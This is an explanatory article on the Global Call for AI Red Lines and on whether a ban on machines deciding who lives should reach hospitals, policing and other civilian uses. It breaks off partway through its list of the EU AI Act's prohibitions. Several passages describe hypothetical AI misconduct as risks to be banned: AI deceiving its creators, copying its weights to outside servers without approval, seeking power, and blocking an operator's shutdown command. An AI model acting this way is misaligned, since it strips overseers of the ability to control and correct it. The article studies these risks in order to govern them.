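# International AI red lines and human control over life-and-death decisions in civilian life

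## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the campaign behind it

On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level meeting in New York marking the eightieth anniversary of the United Nations. The call is an open letter asking governments to agree on a set of AI red lines, which are specific prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that should hold under all circumstances. The signatories want the red lines to be agreed and "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

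One candidate for a red line is the rule that a person, never a machine, decides who lives and who dies. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that "Humans must always retain control over life-and-death decisions". He was talking about the battlefield, as diplomats usually are when they discuss this rule. But hospitals, ambulance services, carmakers and police forces also make decisions that affect who is likely to die, and they can hand those decisions to software. It is much less settled whether an international prohibition should cover these civilian decisions.

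An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by its developers. During training, developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program gives useful output for the input it receives, such as an answer to a question or a reading of a medical scan. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, so that it can carry out a task over many steps without anyone approving each one. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

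AI agents are a major concern for the signatories. In the letter, which the organisers publish with a set of questions and answers as *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, they warn that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively while companies give them more freedom to act. They expect "meaningful human control" to become harder to exert within years. The dangers they list include engineered pandemics, mass disinformation, unemployment and human rights violations. The organisers left out the word "extinction" because they expected it to keep most former heads of state from signing, and because they thought loss of control was a more concrete idea for policymakers. The letter also sets no specific red lines. The organisers offer examples, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but the campaign endorses none of them and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

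### Organisers and signatories

Three organisations launched the call. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) is a Paris non-profit that does technical research and advises governments. The Future Society, founded in 2014, is a non-profit that works on AI governance. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Another twenty organisations joined as partners, according to the launch announcement, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

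More than 200 individuals and 70 organisations had signed the call by launch day, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By the summer of 2026 the organisers counted over 300 individuals and over 90 organisations. The signatories include former Irish president Mary Robinson, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

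The more surprising signatories come from the industry that the red lines would bind. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders; Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind; and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The chief executives of the three companies did not sign, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out at the time, and none of the companies is among the signatory organisations. One Chinese developer of AI models, Z.ai, signed as an organisation. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance also signed, along with several senior professors at Tsinghua University.

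The signatures are not binding, so those from a Beijing institute and from Pachocki do not commit the Chinese government or OpenAI. They are still evidence against the suspicion that red lines are a project of Western activists whom the people building the systems ignore. But Transformer judged the letter unlikely to change policy much, mainly because the United States government opposed international rules of this kind.

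### Why an international agreement, and why by 2026

The organisers call red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. They argue that even rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders, and they cite Cold War arms control treaties as proof that rivals can act on that interest. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that accompanied the campaign, argues in more detail that national laws would not be enough. Misuse of AI in one country could set off a pandemic or a financial crisis in others. Competition tempts countries and companies to put speed before safety, and a common minimum would reduce that temptation. The article also argues that the public will trust AI only if binding limits constrain it.

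The campaign's argument about trust supports national law as much as a treaty, since people mostly trust medicines and aircraft because some authority at home has approved them. The argument about competition is stronger, because a country that restrains its own developers puts them at a disadvantage unless its rivals do the same. The argument about borders depends on the harm. A pathogen designed with AI can spread worldwide, while a faulty ambulance-dispatch program in one city endangers only people there. The campaign's main reason for acting internationally is therefore weak for civilian decisions about life and death, and a worldwide prohibition would need other grounds, such as a claim about what every person is owed. Competition might still be a reason for international rules on products that cross borders, such as cars.

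The organisers base the deadline on the pace of frontier AI development. They cite forecasts that AI systems could be able to copy themselves and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. They also cite leading developers' own assessments, which rate as medium to high the risk that their newest models could help someone misuse biology. The organisers argue that governments will have fewer technical and political options if they wait.

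Their proposed route runs mostly through the United Nations, where four bodies matter. All 193 member states have one vote each in the General Assembly, whose resolutions on a subject like AI carry political weight but are not legally binding. The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent and with a veto. It deals with threats to international peace and can make decisions that bind every member state. The other two bodies are new, deal only with AI, and cannot make law. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI brings together experts who assess the evidence and report on it to all governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where every country can discuss how to govern the technology.

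The organisers suggested that the Panel publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable. Meanwhile, a group of willing countries could promote the idea in the G7, the G20 and BRICS. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, governments could endorse a first set of red lines, building on voluntary safety pledges that leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The Global Dialogue would then consult scientists, companies and civil society, and record a list in an outcome document at its July 2026 meeting in Geneva. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would welcome the list in a resolution and invite negotiations, or ministers from an alliance of states would launch negotiations for a binding treaty themselves.

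This plan is more modest than the letter. If every step had gone well, treaty negotiations would have started in December 2026, whereas the letter calls for red lines that are working and enforced by then. The article on the OECD site describes the goal as an international "political agreement", which fits the plan better because the plan begins with a shared declaration of what is unacceptable and leaves law for later. Anyone judging the campaign against its deadline has to choose between the letter's goal and the plan's.

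The early meetings gave the organisers little to build on. After the New Delhi summit, CeSIA headed its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). "Chakras" was the hosts' name for the summit's themes. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) records that the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva, with the Panel's first report to inform them. Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) describes Guterres opening the meeting on 6 July with an appeal for worldwide controls. In late November he was still asking states to agree on common baselines for frontier AI.

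### The workshops and their six domains

Between these official meetings the campaign ran its own. It counts six workshops in five countries within half a year: in New York in October 2025, in London that December, then in Singapore, in New Delhi during the summit, and twice in Paris. Officials came from the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark, among others, and sat with researchers from AI companies and people from civil society. At every workshop, the organisers write, the same six areas of unacceptable risk "surfaced independently":

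- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

"Independently" is too strong, because both meetings had links to the campaign. The Future Society, one of the campaign's founders, convened the London session, and its report on the day, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), describes the session as building on the Global Call. The New Delhi workshop was part of AI Safety Connect, an event series that two co-founders of The Future Society had started, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. AI Safety Connect's invitation listed finding "areas of convergence" among the workshop's purposes,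 and the campaign's two lead organisers were among the speakers. People who attend meetings to define AI red lines have also usually read the existing lists.

The London session is the best documented of the six. It brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff of frontier AI companies and national AI safety institutes. In small groups, they named risks that nobody should ever permit, then discussed how a prohibition might work. The Future Society's team analysed the transcripts with the help of a software platform and sorted the results into seven domains. Five cover the campaign's six topics, with manipulation and children's safety merged into one. The other two are autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice.

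Most of the civilian questions fall in those two missing domains. On infrastructure, participants discussed a rule that AI could recommend actions in a power grid or a water system but never carry them out without a human. On justice, they discussed forbidding AI to decide criminal sanctions, and the risks they had in mind included prison terms and the death penalty. Both proposals would limit delegation, in which a system's output settles a particular case and no person decides it. The campaign's summary of what everyone agreed on mentions delegating a decision to kill only in the entry on weapons.

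People can also agree on a domain but disagree about where to draw the line. Everyone in London could accept children's safety as a heading, but some participants wanted strict bans, while others warned that broad restrictions would infringe children's own rights to expression and association. The Future Society acknowledges that the red lines in its report gathered notable support but not full consensus.

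During the same New Delhi summit, The Future Society co-hosted a second roundtable, with organisations working mainly in Latin America, Africa and Asia, that produced a different set of red lines. *AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026) reports that participants would forbid market structures that entrench technological power in a few firms, and exclusive control over the data and computing power that AI development needs. Other groups at the roundtable worked on labour, ecology and democracy. Shobhit S. and Sanjay criticise the usual red lines for focusing on technical and often speculative risks while present inequalities go unaddressed. The organisers had fixed the four themes beforehand, so the list also reflects their agenda. Together, the two New Delhi events suggest that the convergence belongs to a large and well-placed community of experts and weakens outside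 it.

Agreement among states is a further step away. The London session met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it, so no government can be held to what was said. The campaign's list of governments that took part includes neither the United States nor China, although London participants called coordination between those two a prerequisite for any universal line on loss of control. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects" any effort to put AI under what he called a "globalist scheme". The workshops are decent evidence of what a negotiating agenda might contain, but they provide almost no evidence of whether the main parties would negotiate.

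The London participants seem to have recognised this. They broadly agreed that the most workable course was to stop waiting for an ambitious treaty and write red lines into public procurement, sector regulations and model laws that countries could adapt, which is quite different from the letter's request.

### Other open calls

Similar initiatives came before and after the Global Call. Hundreds of experts and dozens of civil society organisations backed the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, which include a "termination principle" requiring whoever runs an AI system to shut it down if meaningful human control over it is no longer possible. This ongoing duty makes sense without a new agreement among states.

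In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and named specific red lines, which the Global Call avoids doing. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, they wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators without human control, as well as systems that help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* also puts the burden of proof on developers and asks them and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

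The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, concerns only AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. Its signatories want to prohibit developing such AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Because this ban could be lifted, it is less absolute than a red line, but it applies earlier, at development.

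*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the broadest of these texts, with 33 principles that extend to monopolies, family life and the liability of company executives. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, a coalition drafted it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. By December 2026 it had 908 individual signatories, from Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The declaration is more permissive about delegation than its tone suggests. It states that humans "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", which would let a hospital or a parliament hand a life-and-death decision to a machine if people chose to do so.

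## What makes a limit a red line

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* uses "red line" to mean a limit that holds under all circumstances. Such a limit could forbid some delegation to AI even where people wanted it. Most rules are weaker because they allow exceptions when a regulator agrees, safeguards are in place, or the benefits are large enough.

A hospital might use a program to rank patients for the last free bed in intensive care. Under a red line, no hospital could ever let the program decide who gets the bed. Under a licensing condition, a hospital could do so after a regulator had approved the program. A moratorium would forbid it until a fixed date or until researchers had shown that the program was safe. A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk at which extra safeguards, or a halt, become compulsory. For example, the hospital might use the program freely until its error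 rate passed one per cent, after which a second doctor would have to review each ranking. In a voluntary pledge, the program's maker would commit itself to any of these limits and could later withdraw the pledge.

Real limits often mix these types. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports Anthropic's announcement on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up with development. The pause works like a moratorium, but Anthropic imposed it on itself and can end it at will.

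*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of AI red lines to arms control, the law of war and the ethics of absolute constraints. The treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines require states to ban the weapons rather than manage them, on the view that some risks are intolerable.

### Uses and behaviours

A red line can limit what people and organisations may do with an AI system (a use line) or what the system itself may do or be able to do (a behaviour line). The campaign gives examples of both on its website, though it endorses none of them.

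| Example | Kind | What the line would prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Use | Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons or make critical command decisions |
| Autonomous weapons | Use | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear human accountability |
| Surveillance | Use | Mass surveillance, and social scoring (rating people on their general conduct) |
| Impersonation | Use | AI that deceives users into believing they are dealing with a human |
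| Children's safety | Use | Generating child sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative contact with minors |
| Persuasion | Use | Manipulating large populations with AI that persuades better than human experts |
| Cyberattacks | Behaviour | Uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Deploying AI that helps people develop such weapons |
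| Self-replication | Behaviour | AI able to copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation |
| Termination | Behaviour | Developing AI that nobody can shut down at once if meaningful human control is lost |

A subject such as surveillance can call for both kinds of line. A use line would stop a police force from tracking everyone who crosses a public square, while a behaviour line would stop an AI agent from switching on a webcam and watching people because doing so helped with a harmless task. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which gives the webcam example, concludes that governments can mostly enforce use lines as they enforce other laws on human conduct, by punishing violations afterwards. For behaviour lines, they can also set design requirements that a developer must meet before release.

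A ban on delegating life-and-death decisions would be a use line, since the hospital or police force hands the decision over. Existing law is more developed for use lines than for other kinds. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that prohibitions on uses were more numerous and more strictly enforceable than other prohibitions in the jurisdictions it covered. About half of these were in binding law, and about half named a way to detect violations. The main international debate about red lines, however, concentrates on what models can do and on making developers prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

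### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

The campaign cites the safety policies of leading AI companies as evidence that red lines already exist. These policies stem partly from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen developers signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The number of signatories later rose to twenty. They promised to define thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". This promise differs from a red line because a company that reaches such a threshold may carry on once it has adequately mitigated the risk.

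Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current in December, includes a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic may sell a model that has reached this threshold, but it promises to screen the model's use with filters, tighten access controls, and protect the model's weights against theft.

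The campaign's example on such weapons leaves unclear whether the red line forbids AI from helping a weapon-maker or from having the capability to help. A model that has the capability but reliably filters its outputs would comply only under the first reading.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more exact. It is reached if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the change. Anthropic would then have to log and analyse all critical development work, test its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish a report for outside review, but these requirements do not oblige it to stop.

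Some company rules come closer to a prohibition. The campaign quotes OpenAI's rule to "halt further development" of models with a critical level of cyberattack capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's promise to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios if the company cannot mitigate the risk. Both halts are conditional and end once the company has the safeguards.

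Meta's word "uniquely" is a further weakness, because a model no longer enables an attack uniquely once a rival's model can do the same. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises most company frameworks for comparing new models with existing AI instead of with a world without it. Under that comparison, each new model may add only a little risk while the total becomes intolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. It adds that capability thresholds are only a stand-in for risk, since they do not state how likely or how severe the harm would be. An absolute prohibition avoids the moving baseline, because an act remains prohibited even if a competitor does it first.

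The thresholds also differ between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies set them ad hoc and with little justification. Jackson and colleagues object to phrases such as "meaningful uplift", meaning the extra help a model gives someone trying to make a weapon, because nobody has quantified it. Thresholds could in principle be numerical. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk by reference to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage.

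Above all, companies can rewrite their own rules. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it divided the policy into plans it expects to carry out alone and recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" by itself. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about what a company can commit to was better than promises nobody would keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This is good evidence for the campaign's claim that competition erodes voluntary limits.

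### Russell's criteria

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded CHAI, told a US Senate forum that AI developers should have to prove their systems safe before release, as makers of aircraft and medicines do (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, 2023). But he considered "safe" too vague to prove. He told reporters, in remarks carried by China Daily, that general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to define safety. He therefore proposed drawing red lines around a few obviously unacceptable behaviours and requiring proof that a system will not engage in them. A system that crossed a red line would come off the market immediately.

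Russell and eight co-contributors set out three criteria in the World Economic Forum article:

- **Clarity:** the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- **Obvious unacceptability:** a violation does severe harm and plainly conflicts with what society accepts.
- **Universality:** the line applies in the same way across contexts, places and times.

They add that compliance should be difficult, because a line that developers could satisfy with a simple filter on a model's output would not force them to build safer systems. This demand reflects Russell's aim of changing how engineers design AI. A government that only wanted to prevent a certain harm would welcome easy compliance.

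The criteria exclude some of the group's own candidate red lines. Defamation was one of Russell's examples in 2023, but according to the 2025 article, countries define it differently. Discrimination has the same problem. A ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction is hard to state clearly, because whether advice helps depends on what the user already knows and intends.

Few prohibitions are perfectly clear. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests defining what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The three candidates below have grey areas of very different sizes.

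**Undisclosed impersonation of a human.** A company would breach this line if its telephone agent told a patient that it was a nurse called Anna. It is less clear whether the agent breaches the line if it has a human voice and name but the patient never asks whether it is human. Regulators would also have to decide whether a notice in the terms of service counts as disclosure, and whether the line covers an email that AI wrote and a person signed. These questions have workable answers. The bigger difficulty is that many violations would be trivial, and some might be desirable. Police officers already pose as children online to catch abusers, and a force might reasonably want software to do the same. Impersonation therefore seems better suited to an ordinary disclosure law, with exceptions, than to an absolute prohibition.

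A model would clearly breach a red line against unauthorised self-replication if it copied its weights to an outside server and started running there without anyone's approval. Investigators could identify each step, which makes this line much easier to define than one against "power-seeking". The harm could also be severe and hard to reverse, and no country has an obvious interest in permitting such replication. The main uncertainty is what counts as authorisation. An operator might tell an agent to keep a service running, and the agent might start more copies of itself to handle the traffic. The 2024 statement from the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, as quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024), requires "explicit human approval and assistance", which would rule out relying on such a general instruction.

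The campaign's version has two further problems. It covers systems "capable of" replicating, so it could apply to a skilled coding agent that has never copied itself. It also covers systems that significantly improve themselves, where the limit is no longer clear. The Future Society reports that participants at the London workshop noted that developers already use AI to train and improve other AI, so any limit on the amount would be arbitrary. The red line against copying meets Russell's criteria well, and would be stronger without the part about improvement.

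The campaign's termination principle turns the shutdown duty in the Universal Guidelines for AI into a ban on developing any system that "cannot be immediately terminated" once meaningful human control is lost. A system that blocked its operator's shutdown command would clearly breach the ban. Models with published weights are harder to judge because each user can switch off their own copy but nobody can switch off all of them, and the wording does not specify which is required. Russell's 2023 statement addressed this by requiring every copy of an open model to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down.

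The word "immediately" is also a problem, especially in civilian life, because shutting down a program that runs a ventilator or balances a power grid could kill people unless something else takes over. A workable line would need to require a safe handover as well as an off switch. It would also need to define meaningful human control, because the duty to shut a system down begins when that control is lost. The principle is strong on unacceptability and difficulty of compliance, but its wording is not yet clear enough to test a system against.

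### Why allow no exceptions?

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that the difference is one of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule means before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard means afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to follow and enforce, so they suit conduct that happens often and in similar forms, while standards suit conduct that is rare and varied.

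AI disasters would be rare and varied, which on Kaplow's analysis favours a standard such as a duty of reasonable care. But what a standard requires is settled only after someone has acted, which is too late if the first violation does irreversible harm. Hospitals and ambulance services, by contrast, make life-and-death decisions every day. That frequency favours a rule, but the cases differ so much that any simple rule will sometimes give the wrong answer.

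Red lines are especially rigid rules, and moral philosophy offers one justification for that rigidity. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people's rights act as "side constraints" on what others may do, so that no one may violate one person's rights even to prevent several similar violations elsewhere. He left open whether such constraints still hold when breaking them is the only way to avert a catastrophe. Threshold deontology is the view that a constraint holds only until enough is at stake. The philosopher of law Larry Alexander objected that any such threshold looks arbitrary, because it is hard to explain why saving a thousand lives would justify breaking the constraint when saving 999 would not.

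*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) applies the stricter idea to AI in two stages. An evaluator first excludes every use that violates certain minimum rights, then compares the remaining uses on accuracy, cost and other merits. A use excluded at the first stage therefore stays excluded, however accurate it is.

Suppose the hospital's program would save ten more patients a year than its doctors do. Someone who weighs only harms and benefits would let the program decide. A threshold deontologist would ask whether ten lives are enough to override the rule that a human must decide, and someone who considers that rule absolute would still refuse. Most of the campaign's examples don't raise this conflict, because a ban on using AI to help design pathogens, for instance, sacrifices little of value. A ban on delegating life-and-death decisions could lead to more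 deaths, so it needs a much stronger defence than the other proposed red lines.

Even if no right is absolute, there is a practical case for allowing no exceptions. If people in power would abuse an exception, a rule without one may give better results overall. The London participants expected governments and companies to invoke national security and to claim that superficial human oversight satisfies a red line. A former researcher at a frontier AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

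Simple prohibitions also help rivals to coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who cannot fully communicate or trust each other tend to settle on an option that stands out to all of them. He later gave the example of poison gas, where two enemies can both recognise a limit of "no gas" but would have to argue about how much "some gas" allows. The 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese leaders that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons is similarly simple. The rule "a person always decides" would stand out in this way, unlike "a person decides whenever the risk of death exceeds five per cent". Schelling's argument works best when each side can see what the other does, which is harder with software than with gas on a battlefield.

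### Objections

Critics of red lines doubt that any list of forbidden acts could cover all the dangers. Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, argues that a list would need an entry for every harmful output in every context, and that entries would be added only after something had gone wrong. Lee proposes measuring which values a model puts first and treating extreme rankings as warning signs, and tried this on seven models with about 397,000 forced choices. Lee acknowledges that researchers have yet to confirm that these rankings predict what a model does in open-ended use. Russell gives a better answer, which is that avoiding the listed behaviours is necessary for safety but not sufficient. Criminal law is incomplete in the same way, but it should still prohibit murder. The objection does show that complying with a few red lines does not prove a system is safe.

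A clear line may also encourage conduct that stops just short of it. If the law requires a person to decide who gets the hospital bed, the hospital can have a clerk approve whatever the program recommends. One remedy is to draw the line earlier. Segerie, who runs CeSIA and is one of the campaign's two lead organisers, argues that red lines should also cover the precursors of dangerous systems, which is his reason for wanting a line on self-improvement. But an early line forbids more harmless activity, and one of the interviewed researchers warned that it "could handicap beneficial development". Another remedy is to combine the two tools. The London participants suggested thresholds that would automatically tighten restrictions as capabilities grow, so that a developer is restricted well before reaching the prohibition.

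The campaign presents red lines as the lowest common denominator among states. A sceptic could object that states will then agree to ban only what none of them wanted to do. Even such a ban can be useful, because a state may be tempted later or may start to fear that a rival is. States have also sometimes given up things they had. The campaign points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention led to the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. But the largest military powers refused to join the campaign's other examples, the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which shows the risk of an ambitious ban. Some hospitals and carmakers have good reasons to automate life-and-death decisions, so a ban on delegating them would prohibit something people want to do, and the difficulty would be getting states to agree to it at all.

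Finally, fixed lines can become outdated as AI changes. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records updates to the thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. Limits based on computing power become outdated especially fast, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less computing power. One of the interviewed researchers saw a dilemma in that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the abstract danger that motivated it.

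Red lines that describe conduct should last longer than those that describe a level of capability. A ban on self-copying without approval means much the same for a weak system as for a strong one. Treaties can also keep a prohibition fixed while updating the details. In 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to its lists of controlled chemicals without changing the ban.

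Updating a prohibition's details does not help if the reason for it disappears. Some people would bar machines from deciding who lives because machines make too many mistakes, but that reason weakens as machines improve. Others hold that a person is owed a human decision even when a machine is more accurate. Only this second kind of reason could support a prohibition meant to last.

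## What counts as civilian, and which civilian uses are already banned

A ban on delegating life-and-death decisions to AI in civilian life must specify what counts as civilian. Broadly understood, the civilian sphere covers every use of AI outside armed forces and armed conflict, including health care, transport, public services and policing. Lawmakers rarely define it directly. They usually list the military uses their rules exclude and treat all other uses as civilian.

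### The military exclusion

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that created the UN's scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, restricts both bodies' activities to "the non-military domain". Negotiators tightened this limit before the Assembly adopted the text without a vote in August 2025. In an earlier draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), "non-military" described only the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The next draft applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the final version extended it to everything the two bodies do.

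The Global Call for AI Red Lines planned to rely on the Dialogue to record a list of red lines, but two of the campaign's examples, nuclear command and autonomous weapons, fall outside the Dialogue's mandate. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in a separate forum. A rule about hospitals or police forces would fit the mandate well, since the Dialogue's topics include "robust human oversight" of AI systems.

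The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, similarly excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them (*Article 2*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). According to *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), legislators justified this partly by the EU treaties and partly by the fact that public international law already governs defence.

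The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes it as the only binding international treaty on AI. The convention excludes national defence and lets its parties exempt activities that protect national security. It does not list prohibited uses, but requires each party to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

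Several kinds of AI have both civilian and military uses. A hospital and an air force, for example, can buy access to the same general-purpose model. A civilian law restricting how the model is used would bind only the hospital, while a limit on what the developer may build would affect both. The AI Act's military exemption applies only to systems "exclusively" for such purposes, so a developer does not escape the Act by having one military customer.

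Border control and policing are harder to classify. The Act covers both, but either can become a matter of national security, which the Act exempts. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that national security is difficult to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover, and that the exception contradicts earlier EU case law. The exception depends on a system's purpose rather than on who runs it, so if cameras search a railway station for a terrorism suspect, a government could try to exempt them by calling the search a national security operation. The article also predicts that this uncertainty will make security law harder to apply.

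### Police robots in Dallas and San Francisco

On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas, then took cover in a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, officers fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it towards him by remote control and detonated the charge, killing him. This was the first known case of American police killing someone with a robot. The police chief defended the decision, saying any other approach would have put officers in grave danger, and a grand jury later declined to charge those involved.

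Six years later, a new California law required San Francisco to write a policy on its police department's military-style equipment. One member of the city's Board of Supervisors proposed banning police from using robots for force against any person. The department replaced this with wording that allowed lethal force when the risk of death to the public or to officers was imminent and outweighed any other option. The board approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022, with an amendment that only a few senior officers could authorise such force. A week later, after a public outcry, the board prohibited lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

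Police commanders in Dallas chose the plan and an officer set off the explosive, while San Francisco's policy required a senior officer's approval. A rule that a person must always decide who lives and who dies would therefore have permitted both the Dallas killing and the San Francisco policy.

Two variations on the Dallas case help separate the objections. In the first, a police marksman shoots the gunman. The human decision is the same, but few people would see a new moral problem. In the actual case, the robot added distance. Officers who are out of danger have less claim to be defending themselves and may find killing easier, although they also have more time to wait or negotiate. In the second variation, software identifies the gunman as a threat and detonates the charge without human approval. Many people would find this much worse, and they would object just as strongly if the software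 controlled a gun fixed to a wall.

Objecting to the use of an armed robot is therefore different from objecting to the absence of a human decision. A ban on delegation addresses only the second objection, so a city that wants to prevent another killing like the one in Dallas needs a ban on arming robots. The two issues are still linked in practice, because a police force that already owns an armed, remotely controlled robot could later replace the operator with software. That risk might justify banning armed robots as a precaution, but the Dallas killing was still not a case of delegation.

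### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most AI laws exclude defence, so a supplier's contract can be one of the few AI-specific limits on how an armed force uses a commercial model. Anthropic asked the US Defense Department for assurances that it would not use the company's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. When the government refused to accept any restrictions and Anthropic would not drop these two, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

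Courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The news site The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the ruling was still in force in mid-November.

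The dispute is about a military customer, but one of Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans at home, protects people in civilian life. A law would cover such surveillance by a defence agency if it defined "civilian" by who is affected, but not if it defined the term by who uses the system or for what purpose. The courts are deciding only whether the government could lawfully designate the company, so their rulings will not settle whether such surveillance is acceptable.

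### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act contains the best-known set of binding prohibitions. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned eight practices, in summary:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation to similar effect
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment
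- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
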